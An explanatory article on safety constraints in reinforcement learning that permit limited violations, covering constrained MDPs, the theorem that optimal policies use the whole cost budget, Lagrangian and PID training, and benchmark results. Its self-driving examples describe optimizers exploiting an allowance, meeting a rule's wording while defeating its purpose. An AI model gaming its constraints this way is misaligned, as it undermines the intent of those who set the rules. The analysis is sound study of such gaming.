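# Safety constraints that allow limited violations, and how optimizers use the allowance

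## What is a safety constraint that allows violations?

A self-driving car must stay inside its lane, but it may leave the lane briefly when another vehicle crowds it. A rule with such an exception is a safety constraint that allows limited violations. It limits the unsafe event's average amount, probability, duration or number of occurrences per period, rather than forbidding the event outright. The amount of violation it permits is its allowance. Such rules are used in robotics, control engineering, finance, service contracts and the training of AI systems. Many of the systems that work under them are optimizers, programs that search for the behaviour that earns the highest score. If leaving the lane saves time, an optimizer may well settle on leaving it, whether or not whoever wrote the rule intended that.

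The lane example comes from Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, who use it to show why an "always" rule fits driving badly. Self-driving technology is imperfect, and a car may occasionally have to leave its lane because of crowding or other disturbances. Under "always stay in the lane", a car that crosses the line for half a second and a car that never comes back count equally as failures. Chen and colleagues instead require the car to return within a deadline and then stay in its lane for some minimum time.

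### Why designers grant allowances

Disturbances can make a strict rule impossible to satisfy. In *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026), an algorithm chooses among several controllers under a limit on average overshoot, the distance by which the controlled system runs past its target. Even picking the most cautious controller in every situation leaves an average overshoot of about 0.44 cm, so a limit of zero would rule out every available choice. In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) similarly call perfect safety "unattainable" for a vehicle that faces unpredictable pedestrians and has imperfect sensors. They contrast this with nuclear reactor control, which they say has no margin for error.

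Even where strict compliance is possible, it can reduce performance. In the overshoot problem, tightening the limit from 2 cm to 0.5 cm raises the lowest achievable loss from 0.116 to 0.292. Trained agents can lose far more performance than the best possible policy does. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents on HASARD, a set of six tasks built on the engine of the video game Doom, both with a budget for unsafe behaviour and with a ban on any violation. One of their algorithms, PPOLag, adjusts a penalty on unsafe behaviour until the agent meets its limit. In five of the six tasks, PPOLag earned almost no reward under the ban compared with what it earned with a budget. Its average reward fell from 42.40 to 1.15 in a task where the agent gathers items on platforms above lava, and from 36.37 to 0.01 in a task about collecting health items and avoiding poison.

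The comparison is imperfect because the ban also changed the task, so that a violation could end the episode or wipe out the agent's progress. Even an agent that ignored safety earned less under the ban, with its reward falling from 50.78 to 18.09 in the health-item task. Tomilin and colleagues attribute the rest of the drop to a lack of exploration. They argue that an agent penalized heavily for every early mistake learns to do almost nothing, so it never discovers how to do the task safely. The sixth task, in which the agent must climb down into a cave, supports this explanation. PPOLag learned to reach the bottom without falling, and it earned 194.4 under the ban compared with 147.24 with a budget.

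Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, give a further reason to doubt that requiring zero violations must reduce reward this much. They set the cost limit to zero and trained a simulated car to drive round a circle without crossing its boundaries. With an established method, Constrained Policy Optimization, the car shuffled back and forth near the centre, avoiding all violations in 99 per cent of episodes but earning a reward of only 0.96. With their own method, it avoided all violations in the same share of episodes and earned 7.5. So a good part of the apparent loss of reward comes from the training method, and a better method would avoid it. Some of the loss may remain, since on a harder navigation task their method kept only 68 per cent of episodes free of violations, and no method they tested came close to perfect safety.

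Some harms exist only as a total. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe an electric car whose total energy use must stay below the charge in its battery until it reaches a charging station, a rule that no single kilometre breaks. The second test problem in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB* is of the same type. It measures discomfort in kelvin-hours per day, so two degrees of deviation for one hour count the same as one degree for two hours. A positive limit correctly describes harms like these. Wagner and colleagues accept such a limit for battery use and wear but reject it for collisions, where they see no meaningful "acceptable" amount of catastrophic failure.

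A designer may also allow violations because they can improve performance. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, describe budgeted decision problems, in which the system learns a policy for each possible limit and the user then picks the limit whose trade-off looks best. They think this suits many real settings, where the constraint is not absolute and a small violation may be worth a large gain in performance. An allowance for emergencies serves a different purpose, even if it sets the same limit.

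### Policy, reward, cost and budget

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. An agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, that it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Training searches for the policy with the highest total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task, such as one car trip.

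To express safety, the designer adds a second number. The cost is a charge for each unsafe step, and the budget *d* limits its total. Together these make a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

Here π is the policy, *s* and *a* are the state and the action at step *t*, *r* is the reward and *c* the cost. 𝔼 is the expected value, the average over all the ways an episode could turn out. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average total reward among those whose average total cost is at most *d*. Many formulations also discount later steps, giving them less weight, so a late violation uses up less of the budget than an early one.

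Suppose the cost is 1 for every second outside the lane and *d* is 10. A car that spends 40 seconds outside its lane on one trip in four, and none on the others, has an average cost of exactly 10 per trip and so satisfies the constraint. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about a chemical process with a maximum temperature, where the CMDP does not prohibit any individual violation and its guarantee is only statistical.

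Slack is the part of the allowance that a policy has not used. If the limit is 10 seconds, a car that averages 6 has 4 seconds of slack. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a policy with plenty of slack and a policy exactly at the limit satisfy the same inequality. Since the constraint allows both, the optimizer chooses between them by reward alone.

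The designer also has to choose whether the cost measures only that a violation is happening or also how severe it is. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, uses both options. An agent that leaves the permitted region incurs a fixed cost, however far it strays, while an agent that rises above a height limit incurs a higher cost the higher it goes. With a fixed cost per second, a car with one wheel on the line uses up the budget at the same rate as a car wholly in the oncoming lane.

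### The main forms of allowance

The expected total is only one way to write an allowance. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven formulations in reinforcement learning alone, some of which demand compliance at every step. Five forms cover most rules that leave room for violation:

- **Expected total.** The average total cost per episode stays at or below *d*, as in the CMDP.
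- **Probability.** The chance that an episode contains a violation is at most a small number δ. Engineers call this a chance constraint.
- **Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR).** The average cost over the worst fraction α of episodes stays below a limit. With α = 0.1, only the worst 10 per cent count. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) mentions it as a replacement for the expected total when rare, very bad outcomes matter.
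- **Recovery deadline.** A violation may last at most a time T_rec, and compliance must then continue for at least a hold time T_hold.
- **Count per window.** At most N violations may occur in a set period. The error budgets of online services, which fix how many failures a service may have in a month, work this way.

Safety constraints that allow violations differ in how often a violation may occur, how long it may last, how severe it may be, what the rule averages over, and when the count restarts.

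| Form | How often? | How long? | How severe? | Averages over what? | Resets when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | No separate limit | No separate limit | Matters only if cost grows with severity | All episodes | Each episode |
| Probability | In at most a share δ of episodes | No limit | No limit | All episodes | Each episode |
| CVaR | No separate limit | No separate limit | Matters only if cost grows with severity | The worst fraction α of episodes | Each episode |
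| Recovery deadline | No total limit; T_hold sets a minimum gap | At most T_rec | No limit | Nothing; each violation stands alone | After each recovery and hold time |
| Count per window | At most N per window | No limit, if each incident counts once | No limit | Nothing; incidents add up | At the end of a fixed window; continuously in a rolling one |

Most of the cells contain no limit, or only an indirect one. An optimizer can move freely along those dimensions, and every form of constraint has some.

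The same driving record can pass one kind of constraint and fail another. Suppose that over 100 trips, one car leaves its lane for one second on every trip, while a second car stays in its lane on 99 trips and spends 100 seconds outside it on the other. Both average one second outside the lane per trip, so no limit on the expected total can separate them. If at most 5 per cent of trips may contain a departure, or at most ten departures are allowed per 100 trips, the first car fails and the second passes. Under a three-second recovery deadline, the first car passes and the second fails, assuming the hold time is shorter than the gap between trips. A CVaR limit of five seconds gives the same result, because over the worst ten trips the first car averages one second outside its lane and the second averages ten.

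*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the expected-cost limit as weaker than requiring safety at every step, and different from a chance constraint. A well-chosen expected-cost limit can imply a limit on probability, according to *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but the two are not equivalent. A reader therefore learns very little from a sentence such as "the system met its safety constraint" without knowing the form of the constraint.

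### Intended use, settling at the limit, and exploitation

When a rule allows some violation, a system can use that allowance in ways that are easy to confuse. Intended use serves the purpose for which the designer granted the allowance. Settling at the limit means that the policy uses the whole allowance. Exploitation satisfies the text of the rule but defeats its purpose.

Anyone with the cost records can check whether a policy has settled at the limit, but distinguishing intended use from exploitation requires knowing the purpose of the violations. A car in terrible traffic might use its entire allowance on forced departures, which is intended use. Another car might use only a tenth of its allowance, all of it to frighten cyclists out of the way, which is exploitation. Settling at the limit isn't necessarily a fault. Fan and colleagues designed their training method to produce it. When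 a policy is below the limit, part of each update pushes its cost up towards the limit, because the unused allowance may be convertible into reward.

Published work uses "exploit" more loosely. Wagner and colleagues write that standard algorithms, which became less safe when the limit rose from 0 to 15, "exploit the higher cost allowance". The phrase describes how much of the allowance the algorithms used, not whether they defeated anyone's purpose.

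Suppose a rule lets a car leave its lane for up to three seconds at a time, and the car does so three times. The rule's author wrote it so that the car could get out of the way of other vehicles.

In the first case, a van drifts towards the car, and the car moves over the line for two seconds and returns. The allowance is meant for cases like this, and a rule that forbade it would make the road more dangerous.

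In the second case, the road is clear, and the car cuts across the marking on a bend to save two seconds. The rule's text permits this, but its author meant the allowance for times when something forces the car out of its lane. If the author had instead granted the allowance in exchange for better performance, as in the budgeted problems of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, the same shortcut would count as intended use, although two seconds is a small gain. One shortcut does little damage to the rule's purpose, but whatever makes the first worthwhile makes the next worthwhile too. If the rule also caps total time outside the lane, a reward-maximizing policy has reason to keep taking shortcuts until it reaches the limit. The shortcuts have become exploitation by then, because they have used up the time reserved for vans and the next forced departure will break the rule.

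In the third, the car leaves its lane for two seconds in every minute, because each departure is within the three-second limit. In an hour, it makes sixty departures and spends two minutes outside the lane without breaking the rule. This is exploitation, because the rule's author meant to permit rare, forced departures and the car makes them routinely. Chen and colleagues identify the gap in such a rule, which requires the car to recover after each violation but not to stay in its lane for any length of time afterwards. Adding a hold time helps if it is long enough. The car spends 58 seconds in its lane between departures, so a hold time of 50 seconds would change nothing, while one of five minutes would stop the pattern.

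A log of durations shows the third pattern immediately, but it cannot distinguish the first departure from the second, since both last two seconds. To tell them apart, an investigator has to know what the surrounding traffic was doing and, ideally, whether the car would have left its lane if the van had not been there. To show that the car exploited the allowance, the investigator also has to state what the allowance was for. The investigator does not have to show intent, because an optimizer that has only the text of the rule can defeat the rule's purpose without representing that purpose.

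## Why does an optimal policy use its whole allowance?

Suppose a self-driving car can complete a trip in two ways. A slow policy earns a reward of 4 and stays in its lane throughout, so its cost is 0. A fast policy earns 10 but cuts corners, at a cost of 100. The budget *d* is an average cost of 25 per trip. Always driving fast exceeds the budget, while always driving slowly uses none of it.

A better policy mixes the two. If the car drives fast on a randomly chosen share *p* of its trips, its average reward is 4 + 6*p* and its average cost is 100*p*. The reward grows with *p*, so the best *p* is the largest the limit allows, 0.25. This gives an average reward of 5.5 at an average cost of exactly 25. With *p* = 0.2, the average reward would be only 5.2 at an average cost of 20, and using the remaining five units of allowed cost would raise the reward by 0.3.

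The average cost per trip is 25, which meets the limit, but three trips in four have a cost of 0 and the fourth has a cost of 100. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) criticizes limits on expected cost because an optimal solution may combine rare catastrophic behaviour with frequent behaviour that is more cautious than it needs to be.

### The boundary theorem

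Fan and colleagues prove a general version of the result for constrained Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. They consider all stationary policies, which choose an action, possibly at random, based only on the current state. If at least one policy stays within the limit, but no policy that would maximize reward without the limit does, then every optimal policy under the limit has an expected cost of exactly *d*.

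The proof describes a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. One entry for the car might be the share of its time that it spends cutting a bend. With later steps discounted by a factor γ, the definition is

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\;a_t=a)$$

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. Expected total reward and expected total cost are then weighted sums of these entries:

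$$J_r(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad J_c(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$$

Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in the occupancy measure. They are generally not linear in the policy's action probabilities, because an early action changes which states come later. The occupancy measure already includes that effect.

If a coin toss before each episode decides which of two policies to run, the mixture's occupancy measure is the weighted average of the two policies' occupancy measures. Reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so they average in the same way. A stationary policy can reproduce the mixture's occupancy measure without the coin toss. In each state, it takes each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the time the mixture spends there. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward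 Objective* (Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai, 2024) gives this formula.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some optimal policy π* under the limit has slack, so its cost is below *d*. Let π_r be a policy that maximizes reward when there is no limit. By assumption, π_r costs more than *d*. It must also earn strictly more than π*, since otherwise π* would itself be an unconstrained maximizer that meets the limit, and the theorem assumes that none exists. Now mix a small share μ of π_r into π*. The mixture earns more than π*, and its cost stays within the limit as long as

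$$\mu\le\frac{d-J_c(\pi^*)}{J_c(\pi_r)-J_c(\pi^*)}$$

Since π* has slack, the right-hand side is positive, so a suitable μ exists. The mixture meets the limit and beats π*, which contradicts the assumption that π* was optimal.

In the driving example, the car that averages a cost of 20 has a slack of 5. The fast policy's average cost is 80 higher, so μ can be as large as 5/80, or 1/16. Replacing one trip in sixteen with a fast trip brings the average cost to 25 and the reward to 5.5.

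The theorem uses much older theory. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999, reissued 2021) treats these problems as linear programs, which maximize a linear quantity under linear constraints, and the unknown to solve for is the occupancy measure. The proof by Fan and colleagues uses two facts that they credit to Altman. Reward and cost are linear in occupancy, and any weighted average of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy.

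### Where an optimal policy has to randomize

Without a cost limit, some optimal policy is always deterministic, meaning it never randomizes. With a cost limit, every optimal policy may have to randomize. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008), in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, describe the set of all occupancy measures as a convex polytope, a flat-faced solid in many dimensions, whose corners correspond to the deterministic policies. A linear objective always reaches its maximum at some corner. A cost limit can cut through the solid, creating new corners where the cut crosses an edge. The two ends of an edge are deterministic policies that differ in a single state, so a policy partway along the edge needs to randomize only in that state.

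One constraint therefore requires randomization in at most one state. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves more generally that, for long-run averages, K constraints never require randomization in more than K states. For discounted totals, Denardo and colleagues prove that a mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic policies is enough.

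A policy that randomizes in only one state can still randomize often if the agent keeps returning to that state. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming*, note that a stationary policy may need infinitely many random choices over time. They construct optimal policies that need no more random choices in an episode than there are constraints.

The boundary theorem fixes the average total cost but allows very different patterns of violation. Suppose that driving fast means cutting 100 identical corners, each of which adds 1 to the cost and 0.06 to the reward. One car makes a single random choice before each trip and cuts every corner on a quarter of its trips. Another makes a fresh random choice at each corner and cuts it with probability 0.25, so most of its trips have a cost between 20 and 30. A third cuts the first 25 corners and leaves the rest, so every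 trip has a cost of exactly 25. All three cars have an average reward of 5.5 and an average cost of 25.

What an optimal policy does in one situation can also depend on how common other situations are. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example with a left state and a right state, in which only the first step counts. Moving from left to right earns a reward of 1 but lowers a second score by 1, and the average of that second score must not fall below zero. Starting on the right adds 1 to both. If 80 per cent of episodes start on the left, the best policy moves right in a quarter of them. If half start on the left, it moves right in all of them. Moving has the same consequences in both cases, but more starts on the right raise the average second score, which allows the policy to move more often.

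### The multiplier as a price

The Lagrange multiplier λ puts a price on cost, so that a single number can stand for both objectives:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

In the driving example, one more unit of budget lets the car drive fast on one more trip in every hundred. Each such trip adds 6 to the reward, so λ, the value of the extra unit, is 6/100, or 0.06. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) derives the same formula for systems in which each piece of information used in a prediction has a cost. The formula divides the difference in value between the options on either side of the budget by the difference in their costs.

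With a penalty of 0.06 per unit of cost, a slow trip is worth 4 and a fast trip is worth 10 − 0.06 × 100, which is also 4. With any lower penalty, the best policy always drives fast, and with any higher penalty, it always drives slowly. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that even the correct penalty fails to identify the right policy. An optimizer that maximizes reward minus 0.06 times cost scores the one-in-four mixture the same as every other mixture, including those that break the limit.

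The price and the slack are linked by a condition called complementary slackness:

$$\lambda^*\,\big(J_c(\pi^*)-d\big)=0$$

At least one of the two factors must be zero, so either the optimal policy has used the whole budget or a larger budget would not raise its reward. If the car's budget were 120, it would drive fast on every trip and leave 20 unused. A larger budget could not raise its reward, so the factor that measures the value of extra budget would be zero.

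Put in terms of reward, a lemma in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* shows that any policy that leaves *s* units of budget unused earns at least λ*s* less than the optimum. With λ = 0.06, a policy that leaves five units unused loses at least 0.3, which is exactly what the car with *p* = 0.2 gave up. The lemma also bounds λ, which can't exceed the extra reward that the optimum earns over some safer policy, divided by that policy's unused budget. The slow policy earns 1.5 less than the optimum and leaves 25 units unused, so the bound is 1.5/25 = 0.06, which equals λ.

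Each extra unit of budget usually adds less reward as the budget grows. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the best achievable reward is a concave function of the limit, so each further unit of allowance adds at most as much reward as the one before. Suppose the car gains a third option, which cuts only the most rewarding corners, earns a reward of 6 and uses 20 units of budget. The first 20 units now add 0.1 each, and the next 80 add 0.05 each. *CLAUSE* (2025), which describes a question-answering system with separate budgets for search, delay and text length, similarly interprets its multipliers as the accuracy gained by loosening each budget by one unit.

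A designer can use shadow prices like these to see how much a tighter limit worsens performance. In the controller-selection problem from the previous section, tightening the overshoot limit by one centimetre raised the lowest achievable loss by about 0.12 on average. Because of concavity, the shadow price at the tightest limit must be at least this high.

The price λ also determines which violations an optimal policy commits. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) derives the optimal rule for a programme that must decide whom to treat. The programme should treat a person when the benefit exceeds the price times the cost, after an adjustment for the minimum number of people it must treat. For the car, the equivalent rule is to leave the lane whenever doing so brings more than λ in reward per unit of cost.

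Using the whole allowance is often harmless. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a wireless sensor that must send as many packages of data as possible within a limit on average power, and that might transmit mainly when the channel is good. The designer wants it to use its whole power budget this way. But suppose a designer gave the car its budget so that it could make room for vans. If failing to make room greatly reduces the car's reward, perhaps because it leads to a crash, the policy will prioritize making room and use what remains of the budget for shortcuts. If a near miss barely reduces the reward, the policy will prioritize shortcuts, and little or nothing may remain for vans. The policy uses the whole budget in both cases, but whether it does so as intended depends on whether the reward ranks violations as the designer would.

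### A training method that seeks the limit

Fan and colleagues built a training method on their theorem, called Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient. Like other policy-gradient methods, it improves a policy by making small changes to the numbers that define it, such as the weights of a neural network. It uses the direction of change in which reward rises fastest, *g_r*, and the direction in which expected cost rises fastest, *g_c*. It also estimates the residual δ, the policy's expected cost minus *d*, which is negative when the policy has slack.

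Each update adds two parts:

$$g_r^{\perp}=g_r-\frac{\langle g_r,g_c\rangle}{\|g_c\|^2}\,g_c,\qquad g_b=-\hat\delta\,\frac{g_c}{\|g_c\|+\varepsilon},\qquad g_{\text{up}}=g_r^{\perp}+\eta\,g_b$$

The first part is the reward direction with its effect on cost removed, so a step along it should raise reward at the same cost. The second part moves the policy towards the limit, lowering cost when the policy is over the limit and raising cost when it is under. The coefficient η sets the strength of this second part, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

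For example, a policy might have two weights, with *g_r* = (2, 1) and *g_c* = (1, 0). Increasing the first weight raises both reward and cost, while increasing the second raises only reward. The reward part of the update is then (0, 1). If the policy is 5 units under the limit and η is 0.1, the pull is (0.5, 0) and the full update is (0.5, 1). By design, this update makes the policy less safe, and reward rises twice as fast as it would without the pull. If the policy is 5 units over the limit, the update becomes (−0.5, 1), which lowers cost and leaves reward unchanged to a first approximation.

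The same update can be written as *g_r* minus a multiplier times *g_c*. In this example the multiplier is 1.5 with slack and 2.5 over the limit, so the update penalizes cost less when the policy has slack. Ordinary Lagrangian training also lowers its multiplier when a policy has slack, but only to zero, after which further slack has no effect. The multiplier in the boundary-seeking method can go below zero, which rewards the policy for incurring cost.

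That is a serious drawback when the limit doesn't bind, because the pull depends on the distance to the limit and not on whether extra cost would bring extra reward. Fan and colleagues prove that a policy gains reward by using up some of its slack only when *g_r* and *g_c* point in broadly the same direction, but under their assumptions the expected cost converges to *d* even when they don't. If the best policy has an expected cost of 10 and the limit is 25, the method would push the cost up to 25 and lose reward. A designer should check that the limit binds before using the method. It is also a poor choice when the allowance is a reserve for emergencies, because it would use up the reserve during normal operation.

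The convergence proof assumes exact gradients, an exact residual and a cost gradient that never vanishes. Under these assumptions, the cost approaches the limit, but the resulting policy may not be the best one with that cost. The proof does not cover the practical version, which uses estimates, although that version kept the cost near the limit in the one task that Fan and colleagues tested.

### When the result fails or loses force

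A loose enough limit leaves slack, as with the budget of 120. A tie between policies can also leave slack. Suppose another policy also earns 10 but has a cost of only 10. With a budget of 25, this policy is optimal and uses less than half the allowance. The theorem no longer applies, because an unconstrained maximizer now meets the limit. However, a mixture that drives the higher-cost way on one trip in six is also optimal. It uses the full 25 and earns nothing extra, but the objective does not favour the lower-cost policy over it.

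Restricting the kind of policy allowed can also leave budget unused. If the car must drive the same way on every trip, its only legal choice is the slow way, which earns 4 and leaves all 25 units unused. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* separates average budgets from hard budgets for this reason. The best reward under the two can differ, by 1.5 in the car example, and the gap vanishes when the budget equals the cost of an available option. There are still good reasons to forbid randomization, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* mentions accountability and the difficulty of explaining a decision that depended on a die roll. But it also shows that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints can be computationally intractable.

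Neural networks also restrict the available policies, but usually less severely. Fan and colleagues extend their theorem to any restricted class of policies that can achieve the true constrained optimum. Paternain and colleagues prove that the loss in reward is small when the network can closely approximate every policy. However, a policy can lose little reward and still leave much of its budget unused. Each unused unit loses at least λ in reward, so a policy within 0.1 of the best reward can leave at most about 1.7 units unused when λ is 0.06, but up to 100 when λ is 0.001. The theorem therefore predicts the behaviour of approximately optimal policies well when extra allowance would add a lot of reward, but poorly when it would add almost none.

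Training may also fail to settle on a policy. Common methods alternate between improving the policy under the current multiplier on cost and adjusting that multiplier, raising it when cost is over the limit and lowering it when cost is under. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) notes that the multiplier accumulates past violations, which makes the cost oscillate around the limit. The oscillation can be extreme, as in the driving example, where a tiny change in the multiplier around 0.06 switches the best policy from always slow to always fast. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* simulates a problem of this kind and finds that, when the multiplier adjusts more slowly than the policy, the multiplier converges but the policy keeps swinging between its extremes.

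Paternain and colleagues are more optimistic about such methods and prove that they converge under mild assumptions. But their central result is that the right penalty weight recovers the best achievable reward, and the driving example shows that many policies can score equally well under that weight. Someone who stops training at an arbitrary moment may therefore get a policy well below or well above the limit, even if the average over training is close to 25.

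Training usually relies on an estimate of the cost, so an optimizer can at best make the estimate equal *d*. If the estimate is 20 per cent too low, a policy with an estimated cost of 25 has a true cost of about 31. Searching over many policies makes this worse, because policies with underestimated costs appear to earn more reward for their cost than they do. A designer can compensate by training with a lower limit. Lowering it from 25 to 20 would reduce the car's reward by 0.3, and an ideal optimizer would then use all 20.

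The proof also requires the cost to be linear in occupancy, and many safety requirements don't meet that condition. If all 100 corners look alike to the car, tossing one coin per trip and tossing one at each corner produce the same occupancy measure, since both cut a quarter of all corners on average. No constraint written in terms of occupancy alone can distinguish them, yet the average cost in excess of 25 is 18.75 per trip for the first and about 1.7 for the second. Moghimi and Ávila Pires handle constraints on quantities like this excess by adding the total cost so far to what the agent observes.

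The mixing argument can hold even when the constraint is not linear in occupancy. If a limit applies to the average excess cost, mixing in a small share of fast trips uses only a small part of the slack, so leaving slack still has no benefit when the policy may randomize between whole trips. If the rule is instead that no trip may ever cost more than 25, the optimum may leave some slack, because even one fast trip in a million breaks the rule.

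### Why no intent is needed

The proof compares the rewards of policies and shows that a policy with slack can't have the highest reward when the limit is active. It doesn't depend on what the agent knows or wants, so a blind search that tried every policy, discarded those over the limit and kept the one with the highest reward would also end up at the limit.

An agent can use its whole allowance without representing the limit. In Lagrangian training, *d* enters the objective only through the term λ*d*, which is the same for every policy and so doesn't affect which policy is best for a given λ. The training program compares cost with *d* when it adjusts λ, but the policy learns only from reward minus λ times cost. A car trained this way could average exactly 25 units per trip without containing any representation of the number 25. Finding a policy at its limit is therefore evidence of successful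 optimization under a binding constraint, but concluding that the agent was trying to get around the rule would require separate evidence.

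## Do trained reinforcement-learning agents settle at the limit?

When a limit binds, an optimal policy uses its whole allowance. Training only approximates an optimal policy, sometimes poorly, so how close a trained agent comes to the limit has to be measured. In one large set of published results on robot navigation, about one agent in eight had an average cost within 10 per cent of its limit. The rest were further above or below their limits, often for reasons that had little to do with the allowance.

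### Robots among hazards

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual test bed, which extends OpenAI's earlier Safety Gym benchmark. Simulated robots, including a car and a four-legged walker, earn reward for reaching goals, pressing buttons, pushing a box or driving round a circle. Their surroundings contain hazards (dangerous areas on the floor) and sometimes pillars, fragile vases or moving objects. A robot incurs a cost when it enters a hazard or touches an obstacle. Hazards often lie on the way to the goal and don't necessarily slow the robot down, so driving through one can save time.

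The limit *d* is usually 25 per episode, and an episode usually lasts 1,000 steps. If each unsafe step counts as 1 towards the limit, a robot may spend an average of 2.5 per cent of its time in hazards. Because the 25 units have no stated purpose, such as making room for another vehicle, the benchmark can show whether agents settle at the limit but not whether they exploit the allowance.

Ji and colleagues tested eight methods that try to respect the limit, along with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard training algorithm that ignores cost. They used 20 navigation tasks and six velocity tasks, in which a robot gets more reward for running faster but incurs a cost for speeding. They report each average cost as a multiple of the limit, so 1 means at the limit. PPO's costs ranged from 1.31 to 38.42, so it exceeded the limit in every task.

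### How training moves the price of cost

Several of the eight methods are Lagrangian, including PPOLag, the version of PPO that adjusts a penalty on unsafe behaviour. In each round of training, the program runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and measures its average cost. It then changes the price of cost, λ, in proportion to how far that average is from the limit:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\;\lambda_k+\alpha\,(\hat J_c(\pi_k)-d)\}$$

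Here *k* counts rounds, Ĵ_c is the measured average cost, and α sets how fast λ changes. The program then updates the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost, and the next round begins. The policy usually changes only a little in each round, so it takes time to respond to a new λ.

Suppose the limit is 25, the price starts at zero and α is 0.002. Training might go like this:

| Round | Average cost | Excess over 25 | Price after the round |
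|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 35 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 45 | 20 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 25 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 10 | −15 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 5 | −20 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 5 | −20 | 0.00 |

The penalty weight keeps rising while the cost is over the limit, so it is highest when the cost reaches the limit. It then pushes the cost far below the limit of 25. The weight starts to fall, but the agent stays overcautious until it is low enough for risky behaviour to be worthwhile again. By round 6 the weight is back at zero, and the cycle can restart. The average cost over the six rounds is exactly 25, although the agent was at the limit in only one of them.

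This follows from how the Lagrange multiplier is updated. Unless the multiplier is clipped at zero, its total change is α times the sum of all the excesses, so if it ends where it began, that sum must be zero. Clipping can only make the multiplier higher than the sum implies, so a multiplier that stays bounded still prevents the average cost from remaining above the limit in the long run. A Lagrangian method can therefore meet the limit on average over training without ever producing a policy that stays at the limit.

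Tomilin and colleagues mapped where one agent went during training on their health-item task. The agent first explored at random, then collected items greedily at a high safety cost. It next cut that cost by barely moving, and finally learned to earn high rewards within the budget, at which point the swings died down.

That agent used a common remedy for oscillation, a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller borrowed from engineering. It sets the penalty weight based on how far violations currently exceed the limit, the accumulated past excess and how fast violations are rising, so it can react before much excess has built up. Each part has drawbacks. If the weight depends only on the current excess, it falls to zero when the agent reaches the limit, so the agent has to stay over the limit to keep the weight positive. The accumulated part avoids this problem but can grow very large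 if the agent starts out unsafe.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, found both problems on a task in which a car drives to a series of goals. The version based only on current excess had a persistent error and earned little reward, while the full PID version often violated the limit. They had more success after replacing the accumulated excess with a weighted average. In their pseudocode, this average can rise but never fall, so an early burst of violations permanently raises part of the penalty. That probably makes the agent more cautious than the limit requires. Ji and colleagues had better results with an ordinary PID method, which produced strongly unsafe policies less often than PPOLag did. PID control can therefore work, but it depends on tuning.

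### Agents that follow the limit

The clearest evidence that training responds to an allowance comes from Tomilin and colleagues, who changed only the budget. They trained PPOLag on the easiest level of each of their six Doom tasks, with budgets above and below the default. Its average cost rose and fell with the budget. Tighter budgets also lowered rewards, though not always proportionally.

A second comparison keeps the budget the same and varies the difficulty of the lava task. Lava covers 60 per cent of the floor on the easiest level and 80 per cent on the hardest. The cost of unconstrained PPO roughly doubled between these levels, from 172.93 to 347.77. With a budget of about 50, PPOLag had costs of 52.00, 53.10 and 52.54 on the three levels. Such similar costs are hard to explain except by the budget.

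An agent trained with a fixed penalty has no budget to follow. When Tomilin and colleagues varied the penalty in the lava task, the agent's cost was 92.23 with a penalty of 0.1, 19.13 with 0.5, 6.00 with 1 and 2.12 with 2. A designer who wanted a cost of 50 would have to search by hand for the right penalty between 0.1 and 0.5, a search that PPOLag automates.

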